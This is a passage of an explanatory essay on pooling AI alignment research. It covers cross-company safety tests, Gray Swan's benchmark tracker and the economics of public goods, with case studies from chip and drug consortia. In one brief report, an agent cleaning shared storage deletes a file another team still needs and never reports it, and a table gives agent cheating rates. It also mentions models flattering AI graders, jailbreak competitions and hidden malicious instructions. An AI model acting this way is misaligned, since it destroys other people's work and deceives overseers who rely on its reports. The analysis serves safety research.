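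PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists Anthropic's subjects, and VentureBeat reported the finding on GPT-4.1.

The hallucination results show why comparing models from different companies is useful. Claude often refused to answer, so it made fewer false statements but was less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong. A company that looked only at its own models could easily assume their behavior was normal.

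Some of the comparisons were less fair than they look. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude, word for word, conversations in which people had got OpenAI's models to break their instructions. Claude did better than o3, as one would expect, because the test targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A test made by attacking one company's model therefore has the same flaw as preference data from that model. Automatic grading also distorted the results of one jailbreak scenario, where the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for the grader's errors.

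OpenAI still found the exchange useful. Anthropic's tests covered some situations outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and confirmed that OpenAI needed to do more about sycophancy and misuse. OpenAI also found the tests fairly easy to run and thought standard software would make the next exchange easier. It called this exchange a pilot, but the two companies do not seem to have held a second.

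### One test for every developer

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on December 1, 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company publishes the results but keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. It also holds public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models, and uses the successful attacks in its tests. In a twelve-day competition in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times.

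One benchmark uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In an example Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
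| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

No developer could have produced this table by testing only its own models. Grok's 50.9% might have looked like an unavoidable weakness of current agents if other companies' models had not scored below 5% on the same tasks. Rates vary just as widely within companies. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so whatever keeps the rate down in one model is missing from others.

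The order near the top is less certain. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a repeat could easily change its rank. A low rate of cheating is also weak evidence about other faults. Google's newest models were among the most resistant in a test that hid malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but Mowshowitz criticised it for chasing the approval of AI graders, which a model could do without breaking any rule in these scenarios.

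The questions are private, so outsiders have to trust that Gray Swan wrote fair ones. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker.

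## Why shared research is undersupplied, and why some firms publish anyway

Gray Swan can afford to publish test results because it also sells private evaluations. Most organizations that could write a good test or collect a good dataset have no such business. According to the third premise of the argument for pooling, they will therefore produce too few tests and datasets. Economists have a precise version of this claim, which a simple numerical example can illustrate.

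### How much is worth making

A company that uses a dataset leaves just as much of it for the next company. In 1954 Paul Samuelson worked out how much of such a good is worth making. Buyers of an ordinary good should go on buying until one more unit is worth no more to them than it costs. When everyone uses the same units, the cost has to be compared with what one more unit is worth to all the users together:

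MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MB_N = MC

MB is the marginal benefit, the value of one more unit to one user, and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of making that unit. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive the condition for Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. They should keep adding space until the total the two would give up for a little more space equals the price of that extra space.

Suppose an expert comparison costs $10 and each of five developers values the nth comparison at $1,000,000/n. A developer buying only for itself stops at 100,000 comparisons, because the next one would be worth less than $10 to it. If the five share the data, the nth comparison is worth $5,000,000/n to them together, so it makes sense to buy 500,000.

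If each of the five developers buys its own 100,000 comparisons and keeps them private, together they spend $5 million. Sharing would give each developer 500,000 comparisons for the same total, and the extra comparisons would be worth another $1.6 million to each. This assumes that one developer's labels work for another's model, which is more plausible for correctness than for tone.

Charging for access creates another problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that the efficient price is zero because an extra user adds no cost. But at that price, nobody has a commercial reason to make the good. A pool that charged $1 million would shut out a university group that valued the data at $50,000, even though letting the group in would cost nothing.

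### Who pays

Mancur Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) explains why people with a common interest often fail to act on it, a theory he first published in 1965. Farmers gain from a tariff on imported crops whether or not they paid dues to the organization that lobbied for it, and one farmer's dues almost never decide whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore does not pay. If one of the five developers published its 100,000 comparisons, the other four would be in the farmer's position. The next comparison would be worth slightly less than $10 to each of them, so they would buy none, and all five would have only a fifth of the best amount.

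Some goods are useless until they are complete. Suppose a dataset of this kind costs $5 million and is worth $2 million to each of five developers. None would buy it alone, because the buyer would lose $3 million, but if all five split the cost, each pays $1 million and comes out $1 million ahead. If the data will be public, however, a developer that stays out while the other four go ahead gains the full $2 million. Four contributors would still come out ahead paying $1.25 million each, as would three paying $1.67 million each, so up to two of the five can benefit without paying. The contributors can't easily punish them, because if they refused to go ahead, they would lose their own gains too.

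Olson thought small groups could overcome this problem. When two large firms dominate an industry, each one's choice visibly affects the other's profits, so they have a reason to bargain. In a group of a million, nobody notices whether one member contributes, so bargaining never starts. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so they are about as well placed to strike a deal as any group in Olson's theory. The 2025 exchange of safety tests between OpenAI and Anthropic was the easiest kind of deal, because it had only two parties and each could stop if the other held back. University groups, small companies and the public are far more numerous and much less likely to organize their own pool.

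A group can also get its public good if one member gains enough to pay for it alone. If the $5 million dataset were worth $6 million to one developer, that developer would buy it, and publishing it would give each of the other four a free benefit worth $2 million. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Some shortage usually remains. If one of the five developers valued every comparison twice as highly as the others did, it would buy 200,000 and the others none, while the best amount for the group would be 600,000.

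When the members of a pool gain unequally, as the drug companies in the MELLODDY project did, they also have to agree on how to divide the costs. Members will understate what the data are worth to them if their share of the costs depends on what they report. Giving access only to firms that contribute can deal with simple free-riding, because a dataset, unlike the protection a tariff gives an industry, can be withheld from firms that don't contribute.

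### When a rival's use matters

AI developers compete for the same customers, so a dataset that improves a rival's model may cost them sales, whereas farmers who share a tariff don't lose much when one more farmer benefits. Suppose each rival's use of the $5 million dataset costs a developer $0.4 million. With four rivals using it, each developer's benefit falls from $2 million to $0.4 million. The five developers together then gain $2 million, which is less than the dataset costs, so the pool loses money even if every member contributes. It breaks even when each rival's use costs a developer $0.25 million.

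| Effect on a developer of each rival's use | Benefit to each developer | Total for five | Total after the $5 million cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2.0 million | $10 million | $5 million gain |
| Loses $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $2 million | $3 million loss |
| Gains $0.4 million | $3.6 million | $18 million | $13 million gain |

The public may gain even when the developers lose. In the second row, rivalry costs the developers a total of $8 million. If they lose it by cutting prices or offering better models, much of that value goes to their customers. If customers received all of it, the dataset would be worth $10 million to society, twice its cost. Any benefit to people who never use the models would add to that. A pool that its members would sensibly refuse could therefore be a good use of public money.

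The third row applies if one company's failure hurts the whole industry. After a serious accident involving one developer's model, customers and regulators might turn against the others too. Each developer would therefore gain if its rivals used a good test for faults that could cause such an accident. None of the five would buy the test alone, since even $3.6 million is less than $5 million, but a developer that already had the test would want its rivals to use it. A pool should therefore work best for tests of failures that the whole industry would be blamed for.

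### When joint research means more research

Companies that agree to plan research together won't necessarily do more of it. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) worked out when they will, using a model of two companies that make the same product. Each company first chooses how much research to do, which lowers its cost of making a unit, and then chooses how much to produce. If the first company's research lowers its own unit cost by x₁, it also lowers the rival's by s × x₁, where s is the share of the reduction that spills over to the rival, between 0 and 1.

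The first company's output works out as

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − s)x₁ + (2s − 1)x₂] / 3b

Here a is the highest price anyone would pay, A is the unit cost before any research, and b is how fast the price falls as output rises. The rival's research, x₂, lowers the first company's costs through the spillover but also makes the rival a tougher competitor. The two effects cancel when the spillover, s, is one half, which makes 2s − 1 zero. Above one half, each company's research helps the other on balance. A company planning alone ignores this benefit and does too little research, so joint planning raises the amount. Below one half, each company's research harms the other on balance, so companies that plan together to maximize their joint profit do less.

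The amounts of research are

- separately: x = (a − A)(2 − s) / [4.5bγ − (2 − s)(1 + s)]
- jointly: x = (a − A)(1 + s) / [4.5bγ − (1 + s)²]

where γ is how steeply the cost of research rises. Setting a − A to 10, b to 1 and γ to 4 gives the following amounts.

| Spillover | Planned separately | Planned jointly | Best for society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.61 |
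| 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 3.78 |

When companies plan their research jointly, they do 36% less of it at a spillover of 0.2 and 61% more at 0.8. Even with joint planning at 0.8, they do about a third of the research that would be best for society, because customers get part of the benefit.

In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected their ranking for spillovers of 0.4 or less, where separate research comes closest to the social optimum. They also pointed out that companies find it harder to keep the results of general, precompetitive research to themselves than those of applied development, so spillovers should be higher for general research. This fits AI fairly well, since a rival can copy a training method from a published description but has little use for labels about one assistant's personality. Joint work should therefore increase research on methods and tests, and may reduce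 research on material that is of little use to other developers.

Research in this model only cuts costs, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their analysis "very partial". They also assumed that companies do either joint or separate research, when real companies do both. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* allows for both and finds that they reinforce each other. With two companies, joint work makes up between 20% and 80% of all research, and the share rises with spillovers.

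### What SEMATECH did to its members' research

SEMATECH, the American chip makers' consortium, started with 14 members, and the Department of Defense matched their dues with up to $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered whether it committed members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, or let them share results that each had previously paid for. Members' total research spending should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

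Irwin and Klenow compared six members with 65 other companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for industry-wide swings and for each company's age and usual research spending. They estimated that membership lowered research spending, dues included, by 1.0% to 1.8% of sales. A reduction of 1.4% came to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending. Members' average spending still rose, from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, but other companies' rose much faster, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

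Irwin and Klenow favour the more hopeful reading of this result, that members learned as much as before for less money. Their reasoning also gives a rough estimate of how useful the joint work had to be. If fourteen members of equal size each pay 1% of sales and the government doubles the money, the pool is worth 28% of one member's sales. If a pooled dollar is as useful to a member as u dollars of its own research, the member can cut its own research by 28u% of sales. After paying its dues, it saves (28u − 1)% of sales. A saving of 1.4% means that u is about 0.09.

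So a pooled dollar could be worth only nine cents to each member and still be worth spending, because 14 members used it. Even without the government's money, a dollar of dues would have bought each member about $1.20 worth of useful research. Five AI developers without a subsidy would each need to get more than 20 cents of value from a pooled dollar. A good test should easily be worth that much, but labels made under conflicting instructions might not be, since they can make a model worse.

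The fall in spending could also mean that members simply did less research. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, point out that companies which coordinate their research can reduce it when spillovers are low, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, so lower spending doesn't show that only duplicated work disappeared. Companies that learned less should have improved more slowly, but Irwin and Klenow found productivity figures too erratic to show any effect. The difference is important for alignment. A developer's spending falls whether it drops a test because the pool has a better one, which is harmless, or stops looking for faults the shared tests miss, which makes its models less safe.

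Flamm and Wang also reran the original data. One published estimate, a fall of 1.04% of sales, came out as 0.01%, though another, of 1.53%, held up. Twelve of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making chips. After adding 46 companies and five more years of data, they still thought that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research somewhat, but the margins of error were very wide.

They also show that sharing can increase research. Suppose two companies each need $6 million of preliminary work before they can start a $5 million project of their own, and each project would bring in $9 million. Alone, each would spend $11 million to earn $9 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $8 million, both projects go ahead, and total research spending rises from zero to $16 million. Shared tests could have the same effect in alignment research. A small team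 with an idea for reducing deception may not have the money to build a test for it, but could afford to try the idea if a test already existed.

The members' later behaviour is better evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them. After government funding ended in 1996, they paid more than they had before. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production. But three other members had left by 1993, complaining that the consortium had moved from developing manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers.

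### Which alignment work pays for itself

The main objection to the third premise is that well-behaved models sell, so a company has enough commercial reason to stop its assistant inventing references. InstructGPT's success against the much larger GPT-3 suggests that users valued alignment training more than a great deal of computing power, and developers have paid vendors large sums for human judgement.

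Competition can even produce too much research of some kinds. Flamm and Wang note that companies racing for a patent may together spend more than the invention justifies. AI developers may be overspending in a similar way when each pays for nearly the same expert coding comparisons to stay slightly ahead of the others.

The argument that companies underinvest in research whose benefits they can't keep goes back to work on basic science by Nelson in 1959 and Arrow in 1962, according to Sampat (2011), *The Impact of Publicly Funded Biomedical and Health Research*. Sampat also reviews a study of heart-attack treatments, which found that public funding was especially important for trials of off-patent drugs. Such a trial could save many lives, but any manufacturer could sell the drug afterwards, so none had much reason to pay for it. The study also found that trials were valuable for showing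 doctors what didn't work, and that information is hard to sell too.

Tests for rare catastrophic failures are in much the same position. Suppose a test costs $5 million and would reduce the yearly chance that a developer's model causes a disaster by 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would do $200 billion of damage, the test is worth $20 million a year to the public. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If its owners would bear $20 billion of the damage, the test is worth only $2 million a year to them, and they won't buy it if they count just one year of benefit. If five developers used the same test, it would prevent $100 million of expected damage a year for the same $5 million.

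Customers are unlikely to make up the difference. A buyer who tries two assistants for a month will notice which one writes better code, but has almost no chance of seeing a failure that happens once in millions of conversations. Customers' choices also reward some faults, as LMArena's votes against refusals did. A person who makes a dangerous request wants the answer, and somebody else would suffer the harm. Customers reward flattery because they enjoy it.

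Research on problems that only future models will have is also hard to profit from. A company that finds a way for people to check work beyond their own ability may not need it for years, and by then its rivals will probably have learned it from papers and former employees. Records of failed alignment methods would save other teams time, but they don't improve anyone's product.

Developers do some of this work anyway, including the tests for scheming and for undermining oversight that OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged. The theory explains why they would do less of it than the public would want, but not how much less. The size of the gap depends on how likely the failures are and how much of the damage companies would have to pay for, and both are highly uncertain.

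### Why companies publish anyway

A company may gain from giving material away if it sells something that people use with it. NVIDIA sells the chips on which developers train models, so it profits when more of them train reward models, no matter who builds the best one. If half of each extra dollar of chip sales is profit, a $5 million dataset pays for itself once it brings in $10 million of sales. This would explain why NVIDIA licenses the HelpSteer datasets for commercial use. NVIDIA is like the large member in Olson's theory, who gains enough from a shared good to pay for it even if nobody else contributes. A company that sells access to its own model has less reason to do the same, because its competitors may benefit most from the data.

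Olson called the rewards that go only to contributors "selective incentives". People may join the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, for its outings, and their dues help pay for its campaigns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that these incentives can stop working, as happened when employers began to offer the insurance that had drawn workers into unions. NVIDIA would likewise have less reason to publish if developers moved to other companies' chips.

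Publishing helps companies recruit too, because researchers build their careers on published work and some are harder to hire if a company keeps everything secret. It also earns a reputation for openness or safety, which may help explain why Anthropic released its harmlessness comparisons and later Petri. Reputation is one of the few motives that favour sharing safety material in particular. But attention goes to new releases, so reputation gives companies less reason to keep writing the fresh questions a test needs long after it is announced. It also gives them a reason to choose which results to show, as some did with private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena.

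A company that publishes early may also set the standard. If other developers adopt its test or data format, it doesn't have to convert its own systems to someone else's, and its view of good behaviour becomes the usual one. Whether that serves the public depends on the view. Fear that someone else will gain control can also lead companies to share, as it did with the drug companies that paid for open genomics.

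Finally, companies need to take part in research to make use of other people's. About 220 of SEMATECH's roughly 400 technical staff were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months, and executives said its technology spread most easily through "people-to-people interaction". Irwin and Klenow report that smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor felt unable to pay the dues or to spare their best engineers for a year. Shared preference data may be similar. Meta could make good use of Anthropic's comparisons because it had people who knew how to train reward models and could tell whether the borrowed labels were doing harm. A company that lets its researchers publish and work with outsiders is more likely to keep such people.

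These motives lead companies to favour material that brings in customers, staff or attention, and companies can stop publishing when the benefits shrink. They can also withdraw what they have published, as OpenAI did with its labelling instructions.

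## Drug-discovery consortia that publish their results

Several large drug companies have paid for research that their competitors can use for free, at first mainly for defensive reasons. In 1991 the biologist Craig Venter, then at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), found a fast way to identify genes from short fragments of DNA, and start-ups began applying for patents on such fragments in bulk. By early 1994 one start-up, Human Genome Sciences, had applied for patents on 9,900 sequences, and another, Incyte, claimed to have applied for patents on 40,000 more. Drug companies feared they would need licences from many owners to sell a single drug.

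Sturdy (2025), in *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*, describes two responses. SmithKline Beecham made a $125 million deal for exclusive access to Human Genome Sciences' fragments. Merck gave academic laboratories an initial $10 million to find similar fragments and publish them before anyone could claim them.

### The SNP Consortium

The next contest was over single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, places where people's DNA differs by a single letter. Researchers hoped to use them to predict who would respond well to a drug. In 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced it would invest up to $45 million in the French company Genset to build private SNP databases and patent the SNPs that looked valuable. In April 1999 ten other drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, launched the SNP Consortium, which had five academic centres find SNPs and gave the results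 away.

According to Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, the Wellcome Trust put up $14 million of an estimated $45 million, leaving about $3 million for each company. Any company collecting SNPs on its own would have spent tens of millions. California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME* gives a different split, $20 million from the charity and $25 million from the companies, but by either account joining was much cheaper than working alone.

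The SNP Consortium told American drug regulators that it would map 200,000 to 300,000 SNPs by early 2001 and let anyone use them for free. It eventually released 1.8 million, according to *Openness as infrastructure*, and spent more than $50 million. That is roughly $30 per SNP, compared with at least $150 implied by the original plan. The publicly funded Human Genome Project deserves some of the credit. *A map of human genome sequence variation* (2001), by the International SNP Map Working Group, presents 1.42 million SNPs, drawn mainly from the consortium's discoveries and the genome project's data.

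Publication blocks patents because nobody can patent something that was already public, known as prior art, before they discovered it. However, *Genomics in the public domain* (Eisenberg, 2000) explains how publishing everything immediately can help someone else get a patent. If a university publishes half of a gene's sequence and a company has secretly sequenced the other half, the company can combine them and apply for a patent on the whole gene, which it couldn't have done without the university's half.

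The consortium avoided this by filing patent applications on its SNPs and later giving up the right to the patents. Under American law, the SNPs counted as prior art from the day of filing, even though the consortium did not release them until it had mapped their positions, about three months after finding them. In the meantime, competitors couldn't tell which SNPs were still worth trying to patent, and researchers who needed SNPs sooner had to turn to private collections.

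AI developers have less to gain from this strategy. They mostly protect labels and tests by keeping them secret, and publishing one company's labels does not make another's available. Eisenberg describes a second motive that applies better to AI developers. The drug companies planned to use SNPs in tests that predict how patients react to a drug, and they expected regulators to approve these tests more readily if outside scientists could check the SNPs. An AI developer that wants a regulator to accept its test for deception has a similar reason to let outsiders check the test, although published questions may end up in training data.

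### How the Structural Genomics Consortium works

In 2003 GlaxoSmithKline, the Wellcome Trust and Canadian funders took the same approach to proteins when they set up the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC). The SGC works out the shapes of proteins that matter in disease. It also makes chemical probes, small molecules that act on a particular protein so that researchers can find out what it does. The SGC gives the probes away, though each costs over $2 million to make.

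The SGC's chief executive, Aled Edwards, described its early days to Donner in a 2014 interview, *A conversation with Aled Edwards*. The SGC began with two people, empty laboratories and $95 million. Its funders drew up a list of proteins and asked for 350 structures from it by mid-2007. The SGC delivered 465, at about $200,000 each if the initial money paid for all of them. By 2011 it had solved another 692 against a target of 650. Edwards thinks most partnerships between companies and public bodies set vague goals and are rarely held accountable for them, whereas people at the SGC lose their jobs if they miss their targets.

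SGC's *Open Science Policy* bars its scientists from patenting their results or letting a collaborator restrict the use of those results in research. Before each project starts, they must announce what it is meant to release, and they must publish the data promptly. The policy covers all of a scientist's research, including work funded by others, unless the board approves an exception. Member companies can still patent what they invent with the published results, such as a drug designed using an open protein structure.

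Non-members get the same data without paying, so companies need another reason to join. UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships* (2023) says that only members can nominate proteins for the SGC to work on, place their own scientists in its laboratories and propose people for its board and committees. Non-members get only the structures that members wanted. The visiting scientists probably also learn techniques that published data don't convey.

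Nominating a protein could show competitors which diseases a company is working on, so the SGC publishes the finished structure but keeps confidential who asked for it. *Open data partnerships between firms and universities* (Perkmann and Schildt, 2015) calls this "mediated revealing" and found that it let companies disclose research problems with little competitive harm. AI developers could use a similar arrangement for tests. A company that openly asks for a better test for invented references comes close to admitting that its model invents them. If a neutral body took such requests in private and published only the tests, the company could get the test without publicly implying that its model has this fault.

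### What the SGC's members get for their money

The main evaluation of the SGC dates from 2014. The SGC commissioned it from two outside organizations, the research institute RAND Europe and Canada's Institute on Governance, so the evaluators were judging their own client. Their methods included interviews with people from the public and private sectors and a count of what the SGC had produced.

RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* reports that investors valued the work because it was reliable and other laboratories could reproduce it. Many used the SGC to "de-risk" new areas of science, finding out at shared expense whether a little-studied protein is worth pursuing. Many also mentioned its speed and efficiency. A clear majority of interviewees welcomed open access, which made it easier for companies and universities to work together.

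Evaluators counted 1,195 protein structures, 452 papers and 17 chemical probes and similar compounds from the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) by 2013, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* (de Vrueh and Crommelin, 2017). They had much more trouble putting a value on this output, mainly because many groups contribute to any discovery and nobody could say how much of it was due to the SGC. Their figure of more than 60 million Canadian dollars in revenue from related products rests on several assumptions, and a potential saving of $1 billion on antibody research was a spin-out company's own estimate.

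It is also hard to know what would have happened without the SGC. Edwards accepts that the companies' own structural biologists could have worked on any of the proteins. The SGC may therefore have saved the companies money and widened the range of proteins they studied, without enabling any work they could not have done themselves.

Edwards also told Donner that a company gets $1 of research for each $1 it spends on its own, and $10 or more for each $1 it spends in the SGC and its network. This is the consortium's own claim, and it measures the amount of research a member helps fund rather than its value to that member. If thirteen members paid equal shares, each would see $13 of research for every $1 it paid, even if it had no use for most of it. If a pooled dollar were worth nine cents to a member, as the estimates for SEMATECH implied, $10 of joint research would be worth 90 cents. A company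 that helps choose the proteins should do better than that, but the evaluation doesn't show by how much.

Having both public and private funders also causes difficulties. Governments ask Edwards why they should pay if industry values the work, and companies ask why they should pay for basic science. He thinks the SGC needs both. Public money reassures academics that they are not just working for drug companies, while the companies contribute expert chemists and discourage the scientists from pursuing whatever interests them most.

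The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative is a closer parallel to shared AI evaluations because it mainly produces measurements. American research centres, a government institute, 13 drug companies and two foundations started it in 2004 to find brain scans and other measures that could show in a clinical trial how the disease was progressing. They published the data and the protocols, so that different hospitals could measure patients in the same way. According to De Vrueh and Crommelin, researchers who reviewed the project claimed that companies testing drugs to slow the disease had used its methods in virtually all their trials. The shared measures helped companies test their drugs, but as of 2017 none of those drugs had succeeded, and the first did so only in the 2020s.

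### Whether open access leads to more research

Three economic studies compared material that was open with similar material that wasn't. These comparisons are better evidence of open access's effect than counts of papers and downloads, which don't show whether the same research would have happened without it.

Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Academics could see Celera's data for free if they agreed not to pass it on, while companies had to negotiate a licence for commercial use. The restrictions lasted two years at most, because the public project sequenced the same genes by 2003. Williams compared nearly 1,700 Celera genes with genes that had been public from the start. Celera might have been left with less interesting genes, so she also tracked the same genes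 over time to see whether research increased once they became public. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. The genes did not fully catch up after the restrictions ended, perhaps because researchers had already built up knowledge about other genes.

Fiona Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied mice engineered for research. The chemical company DuPont controlled two important ways of making them and imposed strict conditions on their use. In 1998 and 1999 it reached agreements with the NIH that gave academics much easier access. Murray and colleagues compared research that built on these mice with research that built on other laboratory mice, for which the rules had not changed:

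effect = (change for the newly opened mice) − (change for the other mice)

The subtraction removes any growth common to all mouse research. Greater openness brought in new researchers and led to more varied studies. It did not reduce the number of new engineered mice, although a drop might be expected if scientists needed exclusive control to make creating them worthwhile.

Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found no comparable effect from gene patents. Patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented, so comparing them with all other genes would be misleading. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the differences in strictness between patent examiners, which make the outcome of an application partly a matter of luck. They found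 with both methods that patents had no important effect on later research and products, on average.

The results probably differ because patents restrict the use of a discovery rather than access to it. The patent office publishes applications whether or not it later grants them, so researchers could read the gene sequences in both groups that Sampat and Williams compared. The groups differed only in the legal right to exclude others, which academics often ignore without getting into trouble. But they can't work with data or a mouse they don't have. Researchers had to accept Celera's terms before they could see its gene sequences.

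Patents can still lead to secrecy indirectly. *Sorry you asked?*, a history of the legal battles over gene patents, describes how Myriad's monopoly on commercial testing of two breast cancer genes in the United States brought the company almost all the American samples. In 2004, Myriad stopped sharing most of its data with public databases.

The SNP Consortium's members may therefore have had more to fear from Genset's private databases than from its patents. Preference data and hidden tests are more like Celera's sequences than like patents, because outsiders can't study data that a company keeps private. The 20–30% figure may not carry over, however, since an AI judge can produce substitutes for many preference labels. Celera's example is also a warning for members-only pools, because its terms seemed fairly generous to academics but were still associated with less research.

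### An archive that became training data

Some of the largest benefits of open data come from uses that nobody planned. In 1971, crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that now holds around 250,000 protein structures. For decades, biologists used it mostly to look up and compare proteins. Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

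Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues (2009), some of whom worked at the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), report in *SGC* that the consortium supplied 20.5% of the novel structures the Protein Data Bank released in 2008. Drug companies had paid for those structures to study particular proteins, without knowing that the structures would also be used to train AI.

The European institute EMBL-EBI hosts AlphaFold's predictions alongside other open biological databases. Its *EMBL EBI impact report 2026* (2026) gives an estimated number of users 163% higher than the 198,000 of 2016, or about 520,000. In a survey of more than 2,500 users, 71% said their work would be impossible or take significantly more time and effort without these databases. People who depend on the databases were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower.

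In 1990, an estimate of a protein structure's value would not have included its later use in training AlphaFold. Estimates of what shared data are worth can therefore be far too low, mainly when the data stay useful for decades, as protein structures do. Most preference labels don't last that long. Reference answers written by experts and records of failed training methods should stay useful longer, so they are better candidates for a permanent archive.

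### Making new data for AI

AlphaFold's success made drug companies want other kinds of data. To choose a drug candidate, they need to know whether a small molecule will bind to a protein and how tightly. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes the structural biologist Frank von Delft as saying there are "astonishingly little data" on this. Companies hold some private data, but mostly on molecules relevant to known diseases. AI models also need training data from little-studied molecules and failed experiments.

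Two new projects are generating new data of this kind and publishing them. Pfizer and the SGC lead one of them, Ligand-AI, in which drug companies, universities, hospitals and technology firms measure how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. Developers will be able to run their models inside its database without first downloading all the data. The SGC now lists data for machine learning among the benefits of its open approach.

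OpenBind, led by the British research facility Diamond Light Source, uses powerful X-rays to find the structures of proteins with small molecules attached, and measures how strongly the molecules bind. With the help of other facilities, it hopes to solve half a million structures, twice as many as the Protein Data Bank holds today. It will add the structures to that archive.

Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, which takes part in Ligand-AI, suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to generate public data together than to try more complex federated learning. He has experience of both approaches and worked on MELLODDY, a federated project of ten drug companies. He thinks the bottleneck is the diversity of the data. Companies that combine their private collections still can't learn about molecules that none of them has tested.

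Engkvist offered this as a possibility, and no one has yet shown that the new data are useful. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who develops the open model OpenFold, expects scientists to use models to decide which data to collect next, and then to use those data to improve the next models. Even if this works, the benefit to patients may be modest. Edwards estimates that inventing a medicine takes 10 to 20 years and that AI might shorten the first of those years to six months.

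AI developers would avoid some of the trouble of merging old labels if they made new data together. They could agree on the instructions before labelling began, and concentrate on questions that none of their private datasets covers. But they would have to keep paying for new labels as their models changed, whereas OpenBind only has to measure each structure once.

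## Drug companies that train together without showing their data

Many drug companies hold data that they will not publish. 药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料 (DeepTech, 2026), a Chinese report on the field, cites an industry estimate that drug companies' private protein structures may outnumber those in the Protein Data Bank. Federated learning lets companies train one model on such data while each keeps its own records. The method was first used on mobile phones, where users' data were too sensitive to gather in one place. Ten drug companies adopted it in 2019.

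### How the training works

A round of federated learning has four steps:

1. A coordinator sends every company the same model.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own data for one or more steps.
3. Each company sends back the changes to the model's parameters.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving more weight to companies with more data, and sends out the updated model.

The companies repeat this until the model stops improving. Together they are minimizing

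total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_P L_P

where L₁ is the model's loss on the first company's data, w₁ is that company's weight, and P is the number of companies.

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, train a reward model this way. A has 300,000 comparisons and B has 100,000, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Training on A's data would raise one parameter by 0.4, and training on B's would lower it by 0.2. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2, so the parameter rises by 0.25. If A and B disagree because they gave their labellers different instructions, federated learning produces the same compromise as merging the labels would. It also makes the disagreement harder to notice, because neither company sees the other's labels.

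### What it hides and what can leak

Each company keeps its own data, but the parameter updates it shares contain information about that data. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that tests whether a company trained on a particular molecule. Given one company's update, the attack is right more than 90% of the time. A competitor could use it to find out which drugs the company is working on.

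Drug companies therefore use secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates. In the example above, A and B could agree on a secret random number, say 7.3. A adds it to its weighted update of 0.30 and sends 7.60. B subtracts it from its weighted update of −0.05 and sends −7.35. The coordinator can't read either update, but the two numbers still add up to 0.25. In MELLODDY, the project that the ten companies ran from 2019 to 2022, they added another number that they kept secret from the coordinator, so it couldn't read the total either.

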